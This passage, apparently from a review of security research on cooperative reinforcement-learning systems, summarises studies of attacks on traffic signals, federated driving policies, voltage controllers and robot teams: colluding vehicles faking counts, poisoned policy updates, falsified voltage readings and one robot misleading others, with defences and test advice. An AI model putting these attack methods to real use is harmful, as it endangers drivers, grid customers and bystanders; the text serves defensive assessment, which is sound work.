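None of the eight phases gives green to conflicting movements, and every change of phase includes five seconds of yellow and red to clear the junction. Even a controller that is exploring or under an attacker's control therefore cannot send two streams of traffic into each other. But it could stop traffic for five seconds out of every six by alternating between two phases with no movement in common and holding each for one second. A minimum green time would prevent this. On a real road, these limits have to be in a separate device, because an attacker who can replace the policy may also be able to change any limits stored with it.

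Pei and colleagues looked for traffic that the signals handle badly, though they did not test an attacker. They trained a second network to find the mix of eight traffic patterns that would cause the most waiting over the next ten minutes, then trained the signals on those mixes. In the worst-performing cases, this shortened queues by up to 51% and raised speeds by up to 38%. An attacker would need many vehicles to create such traffic. The original training used 4,800 vehicles an hour, so redirecting a tenth of them would mean redirecting 480 an hour. Making a signal count vehicles that do not exist is much easier.

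#### Vehicles that claim to be several

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) studied traffic signals that count vehicles using the radio messages each vehicle sends to the roadside. A vehicle with several digital certificates can pass for several vehicles. The attackers are drivers who want shorter trips. They are not part of the team of signals and do not know its policies.

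The simulation used the road network of Monaco, with 30 signalised junctions. The signals had been trained to cooperate, and neighbouring signals communicated, but their policies were fixed before the attack began. Thirty of the 493 vehicles, chosen at random, colluded. Each colluder approaching a junction chose to report itself as anything from zero to ten vehicles. It observed the time, which junction came next, and how many vehicles and fellow colluders were in each approaching lane. The colluders also exchanged messages, because two of them might need conflicting green lights at the same junction.

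The colluders trained for a million steps, or about 3,000 episodes. Qu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives average times in seconds.

| What colluders report | Colluders' travel | Colluders' waiting | Others' travel | Others' waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle each (honest) | 83.26 | 15.33 | 121.84 | 25.31 |
| A random number | 70.99 | 3.11 | 131.04 | 34.69 |
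| Always ten | 69.84 | 1.95 | 134.58 | 37.59 |
| A learned number | 69.07 | 1.15 | 138.10 | 40.93 |

The learned attack cut the colluders' waiting time by 92.5% and raised everyone else's by about 62%. The 30 colluders together saved about 426 seconds of travel, while the other 463 vehicles lost about 7,500 seconds, or nearly 18 for each second the colluders saved. The loss varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 13.66 seconds in the others' travel time, compared with 0.21 when everyone was honest.

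Always reporting ten vehicles achieved 94% of the reduction in waiting time without any learning. As one defence, Qu and colleagues suggest updating the signals' policies often so that colluders have to learn again. This defence is weaker against drivers who always report ten vehicles, because they have nothing to relearn.

The other suggestions, strict certificate control and real-time anomaly detection, are more promising. A detector in the road surface would count one car where radio messages claimed ten. Even without a detector, a controller could reject counts too large for the lane, since ten queued cars at 7 metres each need 70 metres. Smaller false counts are harder to reject, and the learned attack still improved the colluders' reward by 65.7% when they could claim at most three vehicles.

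Larger groups saved more time in total but less per member, so the incentive to recruit more colluders weakens as the group grows. The experiment does not show what would happen if the signals kept learning during the attack. They might then adapt their timings to vehicles that never existed and keep those timings after the colluders left.

### Cars that cooperate

Cars can cooperate while driving, while learning, or both. Cooperating while driving exposes them to false messages, which caused the collisions in Standen and colleagues' simulated road network. When cars learn together, a poisoned update can reach every car that downloads the shared policy.

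Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this second risk in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*. Ten agents each learned to control a car with one vehicle ahead and one behind. Each agent observed the gaps to both vehicles and the speed and acceleration of all three, and chose how hard to accelerate or brake. The agent practised in its own simulated highway, built from drone recordings of a motorway in Baltimore, then sent its policy update to a roadside server.

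Sharing updates makes the cars safer when no agent is malicious. The best single agent avoided collisions in 89.46% of test scenarios, while ten agents using the same learning method avoided them in every scenario. But with two malicious agents, plain averaging produced policies that crashed in more than 85% of scenarios. Zhang and colleagues compared 12 ways of combining updates under eight attacks. The table shows seven of them.

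| Rule for combining updates | Attacks withstood without collisions | Lowest no-collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 of 8 | 8.43% |
| Median | 4 of 8 | 7.05% |
| Trimmed mean | 4 of 8 | 7.05% |
| Krum | 3 of 8 | 1.69% |
| FedPG-BR | 4 of 8 | 8.97% |
| DeepSight | 5 of 8 | 12.33% |
| SecApp | 8 of 8 | 100% |

FedPG-BR was the only earlier rule in the comparison designed for reinforcement learning. SecApp is the new one, and it works in four steps.

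1. It keeps the updates that have more than half of all updates, counting themselves, within a set distance.
2. From these, it picks the one closest to their average as the central update.
3. It measures how far the central update is from the previous round's result, and accepts every update whose distance from that result is at most λ times as large.
4. It averages the accepted updates.

Suppose each update is a single number. Eight honest agents send values close to 1, two malicious agents send −3, and the previous result was 0.9. The first step keeps only the honest values. If the central value is 1, its distance from the previous result is 0.1, so with λ = 10 the third step accepts anything between −0.1 and 1.9. Both malicious values fall outside this range, and the result is about 1.

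However, the third step reconsiders all ten updates, including those that failed the first. Two malicious values of 0 would fail the first step but pass the third, lowering the result to 0.8. The choice of λ therefore matters a great deal. Of the five settings Zhang and colleagues tried, only λ = 10 withstood all eight attacks. With λ = 0.1, every attack caused collisions in most scenarios.

SecApp kept working with up to four malicious agents out of ten. Four is the most its first step allows, because an update needs at least six updates within the set distance. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if fewer than half the agents are malicious, the policy approaches a point where small changes bring little improvement. The proof treats all updates as noisy estimates of the same quantity, although the agents in the experiment trained in different scenarios. It also assumes that the server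 is trustworthy.

Every no-collision rate in the main comparison was either 100% or below 15%. Failures this large are easy to catch before release. A policy that avoids collisions in 15% of scenarios has a 0.3% chance of completing three independent scenarios without one. A careful attacker would aim for rare crashes, which are harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues cite a minimum no-collision rate of 99.95% for real use. To be 95% confident of meeting it, an operator would need to run about 6,000 scenarios without a collision.

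The simulated cars could also brake at up to 12 metres per second squared (about 1.2 g). Ordinary cars cannot brake that hard, so real cars might do worse even with a clean policy. Automatic emergency braking that does not depend on the learned policy would prevent some crashes into the vehicle ahead. But it would not help if a poisoned policy braked for no reason and the vehicle behind could not stop in time.

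### Voltage control

The voltage on a local electricity network must stay close to its nominal value, typically within 5%. Solar panels raise it when they supply more power than nearby customers use. An *inverter*, the device that connects the panels to the network, can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy. It can also raise the voltage by injecting reactive power.

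In a cooperative system, each inverter is an agent that measures the voltage at its own connection and decides how much reactive power to absorb or inject. It explores by trying different amounts. Depending on the training method, it may send its estimates to its neighbours or its data to the network operator.

An inverter's rating limits what a compromised member can do. If the rating is S and the panels are producing power P, the most reactive power it can absorb or inject is

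√(S² − P²)

An inverter rated at 10 kilovolt-amperes whose panels produce 8 kilowatts has 6 kilovars of reactive power available. At 10 kilowatts it has none, unless it reduces its solar output.

#### How one inverter affects the next

An imaginary line has five such inverters, numbered outwards from the substation. Each extra kilovar injected at inverter 5 raises the voltage by 0.25 percentage points there and by 0.2 points at inverter 4. Both voltages are at 103% of nominal when an attacker makes inverter 5 switch from absorbing 6 kilovars to injecting 6. This 12-kilovar change raises the voltages to 106% and 105.4%, both above the limit.

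Inverter 4 can detect the rise from its own reading. If it absorbs an extra 6 kilovars, both voltages fall by 1.2 percentage points, to 104.8% and 104.2%. This gives an inverter an advantage over a signal controller, which cannot detect a column held back at the next junction. But inverter 4 cannot help if it is already absorbing all it can, or if the attacker also falsifies its reading.

Home inverters are plausible targets because many connect to the internet for monitoring and updates. An attacker who controlled a manufacturer's update server might take over all of that manufacturer's inverters at once. This would defeat sharing rules that tolerate only a few dishonest members, so an assessor should count compromised suppliers as well as compromised devices.

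#### False readings for a central controller

Evidence on attacks against teams of inverters is limited. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) describes one multi-agent defence, by Yang, Liu and Wu (2024), which identifies the agents with the most influence on voltage control and limits how much a false observation can change an agent's action probabilities. Chung and Zhang's own experiments are more detailed, but in them they attack a single learned controller that manages the whole network.

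This controller reads every voltage on a simulated network with 123 connection points. Once an hour, it sets 20 solar inverters and several batteries, capacitor banks and voltage regulators. The attacker knows the controller's weights and can change each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal. The simpler attack calculates which direction of change makes the controller more likely to choose its worst-rated action, then shifts the readings that way in one step. The stronger attack takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time.

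To defend the controller, Chung and Zhang trained it on attacked readings. They started the attacks at episode 1,000 of 9,000, so that it could first learn normal operation, and attacked with a probability of 0.5 from then on. The table gives results over 50 simulated days. A voltage more than 5% from nominal counts as a violation.

| Controller's training | Attack in the test | Mean reward per day | Voltage violations |
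|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −7.11 | 650 |
| Ordinary | One-step | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | 20-step | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| With one-step attacks | One-step | −9.43 | 0 |
| With one-step attacks | 20-step | −10.35 | 257 |
| With 20-step attacks | One-step | −9.16 | 0 |
| With 20-step attacks | 20-step | −8.49 | 0 |

The one-step attack reduced the ordinary controller's reward more, but the 20-step attack caused far more violations. An assessor who measured only reward would have chosen the less dangerous attack as the worst case.

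The defence looks very effective, but the ordinary controller is a weak baseline because it broke the voltage limits 650 times even without an attack. Both defended controllers also earned higher rewards than it did in normal conditions (−6.88 and −6.73). Better training in general may therefore explain some of the improvement under attack. The tests used the same two attacks as the training, so they do not show how the controllers would cope with a new one.

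The one-step attack shifted 92% of the altered readings by the full 10%, which is twice the distance from the nominal voltage to the limit. Voltages at neighbouring points depend on each other physically, so a consistency check might expose many of these large changes. The 20-step attack would be harder to spot because it shifted only 44% of the readings by the full amount.

#### Limits and backup controls

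The settings available to the controller are also limited. The simulated voltage regulators, for example, can raise or lower the voltage by at most 10%. That is still enough to push a normal voltage well past the 5% limit, and with hourly decisions a harmful setting could last for an hour. Chung and Zhang mention two earlier schemes that could serve as backups. One switches devices to local settings when the central system is compromised, and the other coordinates them without outside communication. Much like fixed timers on traffic lights, local settings are less efficient but are unaffected by false readings from elsewhere.

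Chung and Zhang's controller still chose 1% of its actions at random at the end of training. At 24 decisions a day, it would apply random settings to the network about once every four days. An operator should switch off this kind of exploration before connecting the controller to a real network.

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to disconnect transmission lines while learned controllers tried to prevent a blackout. The controllers had won public competitions, but the attack cut their performance by more than 90%. Some were also fragile to random disconnections, which cut one controller's average time before a blackout from 738 steps to 55 on a grid with 118 connection points. Retraining this controller with the attacker present improved its performance both with and without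 attacks.

These controllers also worked alone. Neither study covers *demand response*, in which customers' devices shift their consumption to suit the grid. The obvious danger there is many devices acting together, since a thousand 3-kilowatt heaters switching on at once would add 3 megawatts of demand. An assessor of a cooperative power system should use the single-controller results to choose attacks to try, then measure the team's own losses under them in a simulator.

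### Robots that influence one another

The best physical evidence of attacks on cooperative teams comes from robots. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which one robot misleads the others through its movements. The attacker controls one robot but cannot choose which. It does not know the other robots' weights or rewards, cannot alter their observations, and sends no false messages.

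The attacker learns in a simulator, where it has access to the full state. Training it only to lower the team's reward, as in the attack tests on the road, gives it little guidance about how to influence each teammate. Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) therefore adds a measure of the attacker's influence on the victims and a target action for each victim.

#### Measuring influence in one direction

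*Mutual information*, a common measure of influence, is how much an observer can learn about one agent's action from another's. An attacker can increase it without changing the victims' actions, by adapting its own actions to what the victims would have done anyway.

AMI removes the part of the measure that rewards the attacker for conforming to the victims' behaviour. A network first learns to predict each victim's next action from the current state and all agents' actions. AMI then averages these predictions over the attacker's possible actions and compares the average with the target action.

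The road provides a simple example. Suppose the attacker controls controller 2 and wants controller 3 to give the side street a green. The network predicts that controller 3 will do this with a probability of 90% if controller 2 holds back a column and 20% if it releases the column. If controller 2 holds back 80% of columns, the average probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The influence score is minus the total difference from the target:

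−(|0.76 − 1| + |0.24 − 0|) = −0.48

If controller 2 holds back only 20% of columns, the average probability is 0.34 and the score is −1.32. The attacker therefore earns more by holding columns back. Its total reward is its ordinary reward for harming the team plus a weight times the sum of all victims' influence scores. With a weight of 0.1, the difference in influence score between the two policies would be worth 0.084 points per step.

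#### Choosing a harmful target

The worst action for each victim separately may not be the worst for the team. If every soldier retreats, the team may survive, but if only half retreat, the enemy can defeat each half in turn. A second learning agent, the *targeted adversarial oracle*, therefore chooses the targets. It sees the full state and receives the attacker's ordinary reward, so it learns by trial and error which combinations of targets hurt the team most.

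The oracle also adapts its targets to how much the attacker can influence each victim. In one StarCraft battle, it chose definite targets for two soldiers that were easy to influence and less definite ones for a third that was not. The attacker uses the oracle only during training and then acts on its own observations.

Li and colleagues tested AMI on 12 simulated tasks with five random seeds, always taking over the first agent. Six tasks were StarCraft battles, and in the other six the agents jointly controlled a simulated robot's limbs. AMI did more harm than four other attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of ten soldiers against eleven, the victims split into two groups that met the enemy at different times, and they no longer concentrated their fire on the same targets. In one of the limb-control tasks, restoring the part of the influence measure that rewards fitting in made AMI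 weaker than a simple attack with no influence score, which supports the decision to remove that part.

#### Ten robots in a room

For the physical test, Li and colleagues used ten e-puck2 robots, a small wheeled model designed for teaching. The robots started at random positions indoors and had to gather in one place, while the attacker tried to keep them apart. The robots' and attacker's policies were trained in a simulator and stayed fixed during the trials. The team ran ten trials of each attack method.

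AMI's average reward was 5.43 points higher than that of the best rival attack, and its advantage over each rival was statistically significant. The reward depends on the distances between the robots, but how badly the task failed is clearer from the robots' behaviour than from the difference in points. Under the rival attacks, the attacker drove away and the other nine robots gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine joined the attacker and the other eight still gathered.

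The attack worked in the physical test, where one robot changed another's behaviour without tampering with its software, sensors or messages. But the effect was much smaller than in the simulated battles, where whole teams collapsed. The physical test doesn't show that one robot can mislead an entire swarm.

The usual physical safeguards would help little against this attack. Speed limits and emergency stops can prevent collisions, but the misled robot moved normally and would not have triggered them. In a warehouse, a supervisor would have to notice that a robot was in the wrong place and assign its task to another robot.

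#### Making robots depend less on what they observe

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) presents a defence called MIR3, which also uses mutual information. Here the measure describes how strongly an agent's actions depend on its history of observations. MIR3 subtracts a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = r − λ × I(history; action)

I is the mutual information, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose controller 3 gives the main road a green light with 95% probability in half of the situations it meets and 5% in the other half. The mutual information is then 0.49, using natural logarithms. It falls to 0.08 if the probabilities are 70% and 30%, and to zero if the controller ignores its observations. An attacker who makes a situation from one half look like one from the other changes the probability of a green light on the main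 road by 90 percentage points with the 95% and 5% probabilities, and by 40 points with 70% and 30%.

The penalty discourages agents from reacting to a teammate unless the reaction earns enough reward to outweigh it. If the penalty is too large, they ignore useful information. In a StarCraft test, performance collapsed both with and without an attack when λ exceeded 0.0005.

Training without simulated attackers is an advantage here because a team of ten robots has 1,023 possible sets of compromised members, far too many to train against one at a time. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the adjusted reward gives a lower bound on the sum of the normal return and the average worst-case return over all these sets. But actual performance may be far above this bound, so an operator cannot use it to predict how much a particular attack would reduce the return.

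In simulation, MIR3 resisted attacks better than the other defences in six StarCraft tasks and in a gathering task with ten robots. It lengthened each round of training by 11% to 17% in StarCraft and by about 3% in the gathering task, where the other defences took at least 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

The physical test again used ten e-puck2 robots, in an arena of 2 by 2 metres, with one or more robots running a harmful policy. MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward than the best rival defence. The robots using it gathered without following the attacker, while under the rival defences one or more robots strayed. Robots with no defence had at least managed to gather in simulation but did much worse in the physical test, which is a good reason to repeat simulated tests on hardware.

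The paper tested MIR3 against attackers trained to lower the team's reward. AMI did more harm than such an attack in the other group of robot trials, so MIR3's results do not show whether it would resist AMI. The paper acknowledges that training against specific attackers may work better when there are only a few plausible threats. An operator worried mainly about one exposed robot or junction should compare that approach with MIR3.

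In both physical studies, the robots had finished learning before the trials began. Neither study tested false rewards, dishonest sharing or harmful exploration on real machines. Even in robotics, the evidence for those attacks comes from proofs and simulations.

### Realism of the attackers and the tests

The studies differ in how much access they give the attacker and in how closely the test resembles real use.

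| Study | What the attacker needs | Where the test took place | Main difference from a cooperative system in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Several vehicles with extra certificates | Simulated traffic on a real city's road network | Signals count vehicles only by radio |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two of ten cars, and full knowledge of the system | Simulated motorway based on drone recordings | Agents learn together but drive separately |
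| Chung and Zhang | The controller's weights, and control of its voltage readings | Standard simulated network | One central controller, no team |
| Li and colleagues | One hijacked robot, and a simulator of the task | Ten physical robots indoors | Simple task with little at stake |

The colluding drivers are the most realistic attackers because they have an obvious motive, need no inside knowledge, and gain nearly as much from a crude lie as from a learned one. The attackers in the power and federated-driving studies have far more access than most real attackers would. That access is reasonable for a worst-case test, but such a test gives little evidence of how likely the attack is.

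The robot studies have the most realistic tests, because sensor noise and imperfect motors affected the results. But nobody is delayed or hurt if ten small robots fail to gather. The traffic, driving and power studies examine failures that could cause serious harm, but only in simulators, and none of them tested whether a physical backup would work.

Operators can partly close this gap without endangering anyone. For the five junctions, the assessor could connect the real signal controllers to simulated traffic and run a harmful policy on one of them. This would show whether the separate device rejects forbidden phases and enforces the minimum green time, and how quickly the fixed timer takes over. A power company could similarly test an inverter on a simulated line. These tests would not reproduce real drivers or customers, but they would check the safeguards that have to contain the harm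 when the learned policy cannot.
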